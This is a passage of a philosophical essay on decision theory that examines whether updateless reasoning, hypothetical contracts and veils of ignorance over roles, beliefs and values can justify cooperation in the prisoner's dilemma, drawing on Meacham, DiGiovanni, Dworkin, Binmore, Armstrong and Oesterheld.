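CoEU(*s*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) × *iu*(*w*).

Here *iu*(*w*) is how much the agent initially valued world *w*, and *ic*(*w* : *s*) is how probable it initially considered *w* on the supposition that the agent follows strategy *s*. The agent then takes the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem, which is what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. It doesn't need special willpower or an earlier plan.

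This is very close to step 3. But step 3 isn't enough to produce cooperation, even with an exact copy, because Meacham's formula has an evidential and a causal reading. Row would have bound himself to cooperate with his copy on the evidential reading, and to defect on the causal one. UDT gives the same answer as the evidential reading here, though for a different reason. It counts everything that follows from an algorithm's having a certain output, including the output of another machine running the same algorithm.

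An obvious objection to all such theories is that an agent seems to have no reason to act on its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question if it assumes that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected value by current beliefs. To those who simply want a reason to accept his theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively right results. That defense works well for Satan's Apple but less well for counterfactual mugging, where even Nesov grants that handing over the money seems absurd from your position after the toss.

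### Does an earlier self have any authority?

DiGiovanni defends the opposite view with an idea from the philosopher Brian Hedden called time-slice rationality. On this view, your earlier and later selves are different decision-makers, even if they want the same things. Your later self has different evidence and should do what is best in light of it. It may have to coordinate with your earlier self, but it doesn't have to obey it. If the two selves together do worse than they could have, neither was necessarily irrational.

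DiGiovanni applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so you can see that the predictor has put a million dollars in one of them. Beforehand, you wanted to be someone who would take only that box, but now taking both would make you a thousand dollars richer. He considers several attempts to show that you should still leave the thousand.

- **You intended to leave it.** Forming an intention doesn't oblige your later self to carry it out, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.
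- **People make themselves do things all the time.** When you plan to go to the gym, the plan makes going easier and more attractive later. When you promise to keep a secret, your conscience makes you want to keep it. It is hard to see what would make you want to leave a thousand dollars in front of you.
- **Your later self also wants you to have the million.** He does, but the million is already there, and nothing he does now makes it more or less likely.
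- **You are choosing a policy, not an act.** The policy is best only by the lights of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes, and you do know.

DiGiovanni also answers Carlsmith. Imagine that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. You are already safe, so she has no reason to do it. He thinks asking why the traveler doesn't just pay is like asking why your mother doesn't just burn the money.

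DiGiovanni agrees that an earlier self who can really bind a later one should do so, and that it might even be sensible to talk yourself into believing in UDT. But he worries that people will mistake an intention for a commitment. They would then make the sacrifice without getting the benefit, because they could always have decided otherwise and a good predictor would know it.

Defenders of UDT have a reply based on what Meacham, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, calls self-recommendation. Consider an EDT agent who hasn't yet seen the transparent boxes. By EDT's own standard, the agent does better to follow a different theory, one on which it leaves the thousand whatever it sees. So EDT recommends against adopting EDT. The same is true of CDT in Satan's Apple. This looks like a serious defect in a theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni can accept this result, because he thinks a correct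 standard of rationality need not be useful to believe in. His position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that a good theory is one a person would want to follow.

In another version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Someone who would pay on both results is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who would refuse on both gets nothing. This version is harder for the skeptic to dismiss, but it is not a pure test of updatelessness. If you expect to do the same on heads as on tails, paying on heads is evidence that you would have paid on tails, and an EDT agent might pay for that reason alone. Omega could weaken this evidence by asking for different amounts on the two results.

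The dispute is partly about which moment matters. Bermúdez (2010) argues that "resolute" choice, which means sticking to earlier plans, seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it can guide action. An observer who compares whole lives will admire people who keep to their plans, but the person in the city has to decide what to do next.

The planner's perspective can also be the less profitable one. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a two-stage problem in which an agent does better without the power to bind itself. A closed box holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent can take that box, take it along with an empty one, or flip a coin to choose. It then bets on whether the prediction was right. Under one attractive form of CDT, an agent who faces these choices separately takes the one box, bets that the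 prediction was right, and gets $125.

If the agent had to choose a complete plan at the start, it couldn't settle on that one. Once it expected to follow the plan, it would prefer to take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average. Schwarz's problem involves no new information between the choices, so it doesn't determine what to do about Omega. But it is a counterexample to the idea that the plan one would have made must be at least as good as the choices one would make along the way.

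Each side depends on premises that the other rejects. The updateless side must hold that an agent should be judged by its policy, that the prior is the right measure of a policy, and that results in worlds the agent knows aren't actual still count. The time-slice side must hold that only current beliefs matter to what an agent should do now, and that being predictably worse off isn't a sign of irrationality. Accepting the time-slice premises can lead to the traveler's death in the hitchhiker case, while accepting the updateless premises loses the agent only $100 in counterfactual mugging.

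### From wanted commitments to imaginary ones

Even if the updateless side is right about the hitchhiker and the mugging, those cases differ from Row's. In both, an earlier self stood to gain. The traveler was in the desert, and Omega's victim had an even chance of $10,000 before the toss. Row had no such earlier self, because Row never had any chance of being Column.

UDT might seem to make this question irrelevant, because it doesn't require anyone to have held the prior. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and prefers "ur-priors", the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. Nobody has ever been in that state, so an agent who follows such a prior is already keeping commitments it never made. It may well treat "I am Row" as one more observation that shouldn't change its policy.

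But even this doesn't make Row cooperate in the ordinary game, because a policy covers only the agent's own actions. When Adam and Eve wrote separate plans before learning their roles, defecting in both roles was better for Adam by one unit whatever Eve had written. A UDT agent who believes that Eve's plan doesn't depend on his defects for the same reason. Nothing in the ordinary dilemma makes what Adam would get as Column depend on what he does as Row, whereas in the mugging Omega makes what you get on heads depend on what you do on tails.

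We can add such a link. Suppose a coin decides who is Row, and Eve cooperates exactly when she predicts that Adam would have cooperated in her role. For example, if she is Column, she predicts what he would have done as Column.

| Adam's policy | His payoff as Row | His payoff as Column | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in both roles** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Cooperate only as Row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
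| **Cooperate only as Column** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Defect in both roles** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These averages are the same 3, 2 and 1 that a single chooser faced, and cooperating in both roles is the best policy. But once Adam knows he is Row, Eve's move depends only on what he would have done as Column. A CDT agent then defects, because defecting gets him one unit more whatever she has predicted, while a UDT agent still cooperates. Step 3 therefore changes Adam's choice here, even though his preferences stay the same.

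If there is no coin and Adam was always going to be Row, his best policy is to be someone who would have cooperated as Column but defects as Row. Eve cooperates, and he gets 4. More generally, if his prior chance of being Row is *q*, this policy is worth 4*q* to him and cooperating in both roles is worth 3, so he should cooperate as Row only if *q* is at most three-quarters. Without a real coin to set *q* at one half, a defender of the veil has to explain why Adam should use that value instead of 1, his actual chance of being Row.

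DiGiovanni similarly writes that, whatever an earlier self may be owed, there was no self that "floated around in a void" before knowing whether it would exist. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* raises a practical worry, reporting that a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists produced no agreement about how far back an agent should go. An agent that goes back to before it existed must choose policies knowing only what pure reason can tell it about the universe. If its prior is badly wrong, it may follow a foolish policy forever, because it never lets what it learns correct the prior.

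The post's more modest proposal is that an agent should choose its commitments using everything it knows now, and keep them from then on. This policy would get the traveler out of the desert if he adopted it in time. It wouldn't help the veil argument, because an agent that already knows it is Row when it adopts the policy has no reason to act as though it might be Column.

### "No contract at all"

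Whether or not keeping an imaginary commitment is profitable, Row doesn't owe it to Column just because he would have agreed to it. Dworkin (1973) explains in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract with a weaker claim. An actual contract gives the person who signed it a reason to keep it even if he misjudged his own interests.

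In his best example, poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. You want to throw the hand in, but I refuse because I am about to win. You can say that I would have agreed to throwing in the hand if somebody had suggested the rule before the game. I probably would have, but your real argument is that the rule is fair and sensible. If I could answer that argument, my hypothetical agreement would add nothing to it.

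Sometimes a hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good argument for holding someone to it. I might have accepted an unfavorable rule only because I was keen to play. Or suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. On Wednesday you can't make me sell it for $100 just because I was lucky that you didn't ask earlier. Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent matters when a doctor gives blood to an unconscious man, but the doctor is relying on what the man would want at that moment. The original position appeals to what people would have accepted in different circumstances, before they knew what they know now.

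The painting case resembles counterfactual mugging in that new information has turned a good deal into a bad one. A UDT agent can reply that it pays because it thinks the policy is best, not because it is obligated to, and that it mentions the hypothetical agreement only to identify that policy. This is a fair reply, but in giving it the agent accepts Dworkin's main point that the justification has to come from the reasons for the agreement.

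In the prisoner's dilemma, Row would have signed the agreement because it would also have bound Column. Nothing binds her in the actual game, so his reason for signing gives him no reason to cooperate alone. He could still think cooperating is fair, just as the poker player might think it fair to throw in the hand, but that would be a moral reason that doesn't depend on the veil.

### Deals that police themselves

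Dworkin accepts that actual agreements can bind people. Binmore's objection goes further, because it applies to any unenforced agreement, actual or hypothetical. In *The Origins of Fair Play* he asks what is supposed to hold people to a deal struck in the original position. Harsanyi's answer is "moral commitment" and Rawls's is "natural duty". Binmore regards both as invented enforcement agencies, and he thinks we aren't entitled to invent anything. Without a real outside power to enforce it, a deal lasts only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game people are actually playing.

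This still leaves the veil a role in many games. When people deal with one another indefinitely, very many arrangements are equilibria, and people need a way to choose among them. Binmore thinks that our sense of fairness evolved for this purpose. Even in a Stag Hunt played once, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so each player would have a reason to keep a deal to cooperate if he expected the other to keep it.

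Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so people behind a veil who knew that no outside party would enforce their deal would have only one outcome to choose. They could agree to cooperate, but they would know that neither would do it. On Binmore's view, then, the hypothetical agreement lacks authority, and players who understood their situation wouldn't have relied on it in the first place.

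Binmore's second argument is based on what payoffs mean. Economists infer them from choices. Writing 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one means that Row would defect if he knew Column had cooperated. If he would keep the imaginary deal even then, the table has his payoffs wrong. This rules out step 3 in the dilemma by definition. But on the same definition, a traveler who pays the driver must prefer having less money. It is more natural to say that he would like to keep the money and thinks paying is the better policy. A defender of UDT needs payoffs that measure how much an agent likes the outcomes, independently of how it chooses.

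The argument about enforcement is harder to avoid, because it doesn't depend on that definition. Wei Dai raised a related problem for his own side in a comment under cousin_it's post. Imagine a group of agents who all follow timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, except for one who has become a CDT agent. Everybody knows there is an exception, but not who it is. When two of them meet at random to play the dilemma, the timeless agents cooperate, since their opponent is probably another timeless agent, while the CDT agent defects. In a group of a hundred with the standard payoffs, the CDT agent gets 4 every time and the others average about 2.97. Wei Dai doesn't conclude that the timeless agents are wrong, but he finds it odd that the CDT agent does best and would want to be careful not to become like the others.

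The hitchhiker escapes this problem because the driver can tell payers from non-payers, so a cheat never gets into the car. Binmore doubts that real people can do this reliably. In *Why do people cooperate?* he rejects the idea that our faces reveal our dispositions, and remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. If he is right, a traveler who merely looks honest gets the ride and keeps his money. Being someone who keeps commitments he wanted to make but never made benefits him only if other people can see that he is, and Column, alone in her cell, can't see what Row would have agreed to behind a veil.

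## What must the agents not know?

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations, so its choice depends heavily on which observations it sets aside. Row could be ignorant of three things when he picks his policy.

- **Facts about the world.** He doesn't know how a coin landed or what a predictor put in a box.
- **Which agent he is.** He knows everything about both players except which of them he is.
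- **What he values.** He doesn't know what he will be trying to achieve.

Counterfactual mugging involves only the first kind of ignorance. The person Omega asks for $100 knows who he is, and he wants money whichever way the coin lands. The veil argument needs the second kind, and if Row and Column want different things, it needs the third as well.

### Two numbered copies

Wei Dai found that his original version of UDT could fail in a simple game between copies. Omega copies you and gives each copy a number, 1 or 2. You learn that yours is 1. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each of you gets $10 if you choose different letters and nothing if you choose the same one.

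In the original version, each copy considers only what to do on seeing the number it has actually seen. The copy that sees 1 and the copy that sees 2 both find that the better choice is whichever letter the other doesn't pick. If both break the tie alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing.

The revised version, UDT1.1, avoids this by first choosing a complete policy, which *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes as a mapping from inputs to outputs. There are four possible mappings here, and the two that assign different letters to the two numbers earn $10. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie between these two mappings in the same way, and one copy chooses A while the other chooses B.

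Suppose the numbered copies play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the payoff of whichever copy it turns out to be. A copy that hasn't looked at its number is in the single chooser's position. It expects 3 from cooperating on both numbers, 2 from cooperating on only one and 1 from cooperating on neither, so it chooses the mapping "cooperate on either number". The other copy makes the same choice, because its calculation is the same and doesn't depend on which number it has. Unlike Adam and Eve, who have separate plans, the copies have one policy that covers both players.

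The result depends on each copy choosing the mapping before it learns its number. A copy that knows it is number 1 prefers the mapping on which only number 2 cooperates, because it would then get 4. Number 2 prefers the mapping on which only number 1 cooperates. If each follows the mapping it prefers, both defect and each gets 1.

In an online discussion of Wei Dai's example, one reader worried that once an agent has learned its number, it may want something different and have no reason to pretend otherwise. If number 1 died when the letters matched and number 2 died when they differed, the reader would choose a letter at random so that his copy couldn't take advantage of him. Exactly one copy dies whatever they do, so every policy gives a copy that hasn't seen its number an even chance of survival. A veil of ignorance can't help in games like this, where the players have nothing to gain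 by cooperating.

Another reader replied that an agent who expects its preferences to change has even more reason to decide before looking, because a later self with different aims may work against the present one. The two eventually agreed that the "input" to UDT should be whatever information the agent hasn't yet processed, and that everything it has already processed belongs to its decision procedure. This rule is sensible for building a machine, which can store its number unread until it has chosen a policy. It is less helpful to Row, who has always known that he is Row and so can't leave that information unprocessed.

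### What does a selfish copy want?

The copies could share a policy because each wanted the payoff of "whichever copy I am". Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that identical agents with this kind of preference can still want different things. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and support opposite sides in a war. Similarly, two selfish copies both want everything for "me", but each would take any gain for itself.

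One of Armstrong's principles is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, so the principle doesn't cover them. He therefore adds another principle, "irrelevant inside details": if two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination gives every agent the same utility in both, the agents should decide the same way in both.

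Two identical copies can reach only mutual cooperation or mutual defection. These outcomes are worth 3 and 1 both to a selfish copy and to one that cares about the average payoff. The copy that cares about the average obviously cooperates, so by this principle the selfish copy should too.

A causal decision theorist could object, as Armstrong admits, that the principle assumes an evidential theory from the start. He answers that any agent would want others to follow the principle, and that selfish agents could see it as a deal that benefits them all if they all keep it. But the veil argument was supposed to explain why selfish agents should keep such a deal, so a defender can't simply assume that they should.

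Selfishness is also hard to define when an agent might not have existed. In one of Armstrong's examples, a fair coin determines how many people are created. On heads, either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White is created, with equal chances. On tails, both are created, in separate rooms. They are identical apart from their names. A machine offers everyone who exists a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The table gives Beauty's gain if everyone who exists pays *x* pounds for a coupon.

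| | Heads, only Beauty exists | Heads, only Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physically selfish** | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| **Psychologically selfish** | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

The three worlds have probabilities of one quarter, one quarter and one half. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person called Beauty, so she doesn't mind what Snow White loses in the world where Beauty doesn't exist. Her expected gain is 1/2 − 3*x*/4, which is positive when *x* is below two-thirds of a pound. A psychologically selfish Beauty treats whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person would have the same mind. Her expected gain is 1/2 − *x*.

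Two people who would both call themselves selfish can disagree about which lives they might have led. The physically selfish Beauty includes in her calculation a world where she was never born. Armstrong mentions Rawls's veil in discussing this case, but doubts that it can extend to not knowing whether one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies certainly exist, so both kinds of selfishness favor the policy under which both cooperate.

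*Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes three ways to build a selfish agent, and they have different consequences for the veil.

- **Its utility depends on what it perceives.** Two copies then have the same goal, such as seeing a large payoff arrive, and can choose a common policy for achieving it.
- **Its utility depends on the world and includes a fixed description of the agent.** If the descriptions pick out different players, number 1 wants number 1 to do well even before it reads its number, so ignoring the number doesn't make it care about number 2.
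- **Its utility depends on the world and changes as it learns.** The agent might start out caring about both copies and stop caring about number 2 when it discovers that it is number 1. Its earlier preferences would then be a real version of the veil.

UDT fits the second design. It allows an agent to value one copy more than another, but learning which copy it is can't change how much the agent values each. Human selfishness seems closer to the third, since people care about "me", whoever that turns out to be. If an agent of this third kind could rewrite itself before reading its number, it would have a reason to make its concern for both copies permanent, because it would then expect a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

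### A paperclip maker and a staple maker

Suppose Row values only paperclips and Column values only staples, and the payoffs in the table are numbers of paperclips for Row and staples for Column. Row can ignore everything he has observed, including what his factory looks like, which universe he is in and even whether his position is Row's or Column's. But he still wants only paperclips, so he gives no weight to Column's staples, no matter how much of this kind of information he ignores.

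The average over the two players therefore never appears in his calculation. He ranks the outcome where he defects and she cooperates first, because it gives him four paperclips, and the four staples she would get from the reverse are worth nothing to him. To produce the average, he would have to treat "I value paperclips" as another observation to set aside, and choose as someone who might equally well have valued staples. UDT starts from a utility function and doesn't say to do this. The veil argument needs a second veil, over values. (It also needs a way of comparing a paperclip with a staple.)

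Armstrong's method for agents who differ doesn't use a veil. He defines a "linking" between two agents as a restriction on the combinations of decisions they could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "We will make the same choice" is self-confirming, because players who both believe it each expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. "We will make opposite choices" is not self-confirming, because each would expect 4 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so both would defect.

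An agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. A paperclip maker and a staple maker could both be such agents. But Armstrong notes that an agent that follows causal decision theory can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will act as if the two decisions were independent. If both players believe this, both defect, which confirms their beliefs. Row therefore needs some reason to think that Column has adopted the belief that leads to a better outcome.

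Differences in values also limit when agents can treat their decisions as linked. Armstrong imagines that each person offered the tails coupon has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing it at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the color. The two can still rely on deciding alike when the price is below about 67 pence or above about 72. At prices in between, assuming that they will decide alike no longer ensures that they do.

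When the differences are larger, agents can disagree about who should get most of the gain from cooperating. Armstrong says that the problem then becomes a negotiation, and that his theory is incomplete until someone adds a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide the gains. *SUDT*, a post that applies a simplified UDT to puzzles about one's own existence, similarly acknowledges that very symmetric games are the only ones updateless theorists have any idea how to solve.

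### Five ways to merge

An online discussion of how idealized agents could merge into a single agent reaches a veil over values in a different way. It presents five proposals, each meant to fix a problem with the one before.

In the first proposal, the agents combine into one that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights set by bargaining. If their beliefs differ, this can miss arrangements that both would prefer. Suppose two agents have ten units of resources to use tomorrow. One is 90 percent sure of rain, and the other is 90 percent sure of dry weather. An equal split would give them five units each. Both would prefer to give everything to the agent who expects rain if it rains and to the other if it doesn't, because each would then expect nine units. The second proposal therefore shifts the weights over time toward whoever predicts better.

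This still misses possible gains from acausal trade, in which agents who can't affect or contact each other help each other because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Suppose a unit of material makes one paperclip or ten staples in one universe, and ten paperclips or one staple in another. A paperclip maker lives in the first and a staple maker in the second, and each has one unit. If each makes what it wants, they produce one paperclip and one staple. If each makes what the other wants, they produce ten of each. So the third proposal adds that each agent must keep the commitments that "logically earlier" versions of itself would have made, meaning versions that had worked out less about their situation.

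This creates an incentive to commit as early as possible, which can lead to a commitment race. The fourth proposal is that each agent also keeps the commitments it would have made from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing who it was or what it valued. The author thinks agents behind the veil wouldn't have wanted destructive races.

The fifth proposal concerns which prior to use behind the veil. How a race works helps explain why the author needs the last two.

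### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Agents who reason about each other can have the same problem without any visible act. Suppose Row plans to work out what Column will do and then make his best reply. If Column foresees this, she can commit to driving straight, knowing he will swerve. Row can prevent this by committing first. He may want to do so before thinking carefully about Column, because he might discover that she has committed and then give in. An agent commits first in this sense if the other learns of its commitment, or works it out, before making its own, whichever commitment comes earlier by the clock.

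Such commitments can be disastrous even when both agents mean well. Suppose two agents each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses a different standard. Each may then see a demand that the other considers reasonable as bullying, and neither can back down.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Row gains nothing by committing to defect, because Column's best reply is to defect too. Once they can make a contract, a race to commit can start. Row could hold out for the coin-toss contract that gives him 3.5 and Column 1.5, and she could hold out for the one with those payoffs reversed. If both hold out, they sign nothing and both defect.

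| Row's payoff | Column is open to offers | Column holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is open to offers** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Row holds out** | 3.5 | 1 |

This is a game of Chicken about which contract to sign. If one person behind a veil chose a rule for both players, he would forbid holding out, because a payoff of 3 is better than 1. He wouldn't let just one player hold out either, since the average payoff would then be 2.5.

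But if he could choose only how he himself acted, he would still want to hold out against someone who was open to offers, whichever role he had. So the fourth proposal prevents races only if the veil binds everybody, or if each agent can count on the others to adopt it too. Step 2 of the veil argument had the same weakness.

Even without a veil, agents might also avoid races to commit by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Suppose two people must divide $10 and you think $5 each is fair. The other person demands $6 and threatens to leave you both with nothing if you refuse. You can accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths, so that his demand earns him slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. Committing early then gains him nothing. This seems a good response to a single greedy opponent, but it assumes you already know what is fair. If the other person sincerely thinks $6 is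 his fair share, you will both sometimes end up with nothing.

### Whose prior?

Someone behind a veil over values needs probabilities for the agents he might be. The proposals' author raises this difficulty himself. If agents set aside their position, then their beliefs, and finally their values, the prior decides everything. But someone who doesn't know who he is or what he values seems to have no way of knowing his prior.

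The fifth proposal is to use a Schelling prior, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out. Commitments made behind the veil are useful only if other agents believe them, so the agents should use a prior that nobody could suspect of being chosen for personal advantage and that many kinds of agents can easily reason about. The author wants the prior that best promotes cooperation, and admits that the resulting agent would be impossible to compute.

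One reader didn't see how this resolved the difficulty, and the argument does seem to have a gap. The prior that best promotes cooperation depends on which agents exist and how they think, but an agent behind a complete veil has no beliefs about either. If agents choose the prior after learning these things, they also know which prior favors them.

Another critic argued that the race would start again at this level, and gave an example in which most minds find five different priors natural. They would avoid a great deal of conflict if they all adopted the same one, but agent A might do slightly better under the third prior and agent B slightly worse. A could then commit very early to accepting only the third, expecting the others to give in.

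If the players are labeled Row and Column, they could disagree about which prior to use. One natural prior gives each player an equal chance of being Row or Column. Another makes the chances proportional to the resources each player controls. If Row controls four times as much as Column, the second prior gives an 80 percent chance of being Row. Having only Column cooperate then has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Row would therefore prefer that everyone use the second prior, and Column would prefer the first. Both priors are simple, and each player can argue for the one they prefer without mentioning self-interest.

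The critic concedes that agents are somewhat less likely to be stubborn about priors than about ordinary demands, and he thinks a veil might still mostly prevent races among the agents that actually exist. But he denies that there is a general theoretical solution.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* reaches a similar conclusion about UDT. Yudkowsky objects in a comment that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to whatever they learn as their past selves would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that an agent still has to decide in advance how far its actions should depend on what it learns about others. That decision depends on its prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. Telling them all to choose the nicest equilibrium doesn't help, because they may disagree about which one is nicest.

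He also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Greater intelligence makes a player better at beating a human at Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be like playing against the copy, because agents that get better at finding ways to cooperate also get better at finding ways to take a little more.

The last objection to the veil over values is that agents behind it may endorse aggression. Behind the veil, you don't know whether you are a powerful agent or a weak one. Suppose the powerful agent would gain 100 units from making a threat and the weak one would lose 10. If you were equally likely to be either, you would expect to gain 45 from a rule that allowed the threat.

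The proposer replied that he didn't see a problem, because aggression is the best outcome if the strong gain more than the weak lose. The critic answered with the example of an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips. If *n* paperclips are worth 2ⁿ to it, going from ten to twenty raises its utility by more than a million. Even if only one agent in ten thousand were like this, its gain would add more than 100 to average utility, enough to justify large losses for everybody else. The critic cares about happy people and doesn't want to give up his resources for paperclips. He isn't a preference utilitarian, though he thinks he might have to accept the result if he were.

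The paper's reply seems right about what an agent behind the veil should choose. A chooser who goes by averages should allow aggression when the gains are large enough, just as a single chooser prefers the lopsided outcome in a prisoner's dilemma where the payoff of 4 is raised to 7. But the critic knows what he values, and the reply gives him no reason to act as if he didn't. So the veil over values rules out only conflict that is wasteful on average, and it may require some agents to give up nearly everything they care about.

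### When both roles are really occupied

A player doesn't have to imagine being someone else if the universe is large enough to contain many players in both positions. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter's experiment. Each of twenty people can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. They can't communicate, but they know they were chosen because they think alike. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets $43.

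Suppose that your cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *c*. You expect to gain 19 × 2 × *c* = 38*c* dollars and give up 5, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate if *c* is more than about 13 percent. With more players, a smaller correlation would be enough.

Oesterheld argues that civilizations in a very large universe are in a similar position. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering is left. She can produce one more unit of value by her own standards, or a hundred by the standards of distant agents who value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who values interesting things may live in a world that is already full of them but also full of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. If the two agents think about such choices in similar ways, each one's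 decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

An agent may help someone who could never help her, because this makes it more likely that agents who can help her will do so. But she has to care about what happens in places she will never see, and the others have to care about what happens where she is. Agents with different values also have to be able to reason similarly, or her decisions would be correlated only with those of agents who already want the same things.

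Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi's chooser would do something similar behind the veil, but for a different reason. A paperclip maker can know what it values and still give weight to staples, because it expects to get more paperclips in other places, not because it might have been a staple maker.

### A condition for large worlds

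We can work out when this is worthwhile using the example of the two strangers from distant civilizations who played for their survival. Each accepts a 1 percent risk of death by cooperating or imposes a 2 percent risk on the other by defecting. Suppose that very many pairs across the universe play this game. For each player, let *C* be how much more likely that player is to cooperate if Row does, and let *K* be how much Row values that player's survival compared with his own. Both are 1 for Row himself. E[ ] denotes the average over all the players.

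1. If Row cooperates, the fraction of players who cooperate rises by E[*C*].
2. Each extra cooperator spares an opponent a 2 percent risk. If opponents are a random sample of the players, Row values their survival at E[*K*] on average, so the benefit per player is 0.02 × E[*C*] × E[*K*].
3. Each extra cooperator also accepts a 1 percent risk. These people aren't a random sample, because they are the ones whose choices go with Row's. The cost per player is therefore 0.01 × E[*CK*], the average of the two quantities multiplied together for each player.
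4. An evidential reasoner should cooperate if the benefit is larger than the cost, or

2 × E[*C*] × E[*K*] > E[*CK*].

With the standard payoffs, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, the 2 becomes a 3.

If Row cares equally about everyone, the condition holds whenever E[*C*] is above zero, because E[*CK*] is then E[*C*] × E[*K*]. If he cares only about himself and there are *N* players, E[*K*] and E[*CK*] are both 1/*N*. The *N* cancels, and he should cooperate only if E[*C*] is more than one half. A larger universe gives him no more reason to cooperate, because he gains nothing when strangers cooperate with each other.

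Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose Row values every other player's survival at a hundredth of his own, and his cooperating makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate. In a single game, kindness and correlation add up to 0.011, far below the 0.5 he would need. In a large world, the result depends on how many players there are.

| Number of players | 2 × E[*C*] × E[*K*], in millionths | E[*CK*], in millionths | What Row should do |
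|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 22 | 110 | Defect |
| **1,000,000** | 20 | 11 | Cooperate |

In the smaller world, Row's own risk accounts for most of the loss, because he is the only player who scores 1 on both measures. In the larger world, the many strangers who are slightly correlated with him outweigh his own risk. With these numbers, the change happens at a little under 100,000 players.

An agent doesn't have to be kind to use the same reasoning. A paperclip maker that wants paperclips to exist everywhere can use it because it cares about what happens far away, but one that wants only its own factory to produce paperclips can't.

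Size doesn't help much if Row cares mainly about people who think like him. Suppose a fraction *f* of the players have the same positive *C* and *K*, and everyone else has zero for both. The condition becomes 2*f*² > *f*, so the group must include more than half of all players. Otherwise, the people he cares about bear the loss from cooperating, and most of the benefit goes to people he doesn't care about.

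The correlations are also very hard to estimate, and the person who worked out this condition thinks there is a good chance that the whole picture is wrong. Oesterheld points out that on Earth we usually have other evidence about how people behave, so our own choice is weaker evidence of theirs. Row can't observe how distant civilizations play, so his own choice can be stronger evidence. The correlations may also be stronger under an updateless version of EDT, because it ignores some of the information that would otherwise distinguish the players.

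## Which outcome would be chosen when the players are not alike?

In step 1 of the veil argument, a player who doesn't know his role prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This is true in every prisoner's dilemma, since both players have that preference even when they know their roles. But he must also prefer mutual cooperation to the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, because in step 2 he binds both players to whatever he likes best. With the standard payoffs he does, but with some others he prefers a different outcome, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

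### A prize worth gambling for

When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 7 instead of 4, a chooser who maximizes the average payoff has one player cooperate and the other defect, because the expected payoff is 3.5, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

Once the players learn their roles, one gets a payoff of 7 and the other gets 0. The loser would have been better off if both had defected, which would have given him 1. So the outcome chosen behind the veil is not a Pareto improvement over the Nash equilibrium, even though it raised each player's expected payoff from 1 to 3.5.

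Caution gives a player no further reason to refuse this gamble, because the payoffs already account for it. In the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the numbers are set so that a person ranks lotteries by their average utility. If Row's payoffs are 7, 3 and 0, he would swap a certain 3 for a coin toss between 7 and 0, which averages 3.5. If he is too cautious to make that swap, 7 is too high relative to the other two payoffs.

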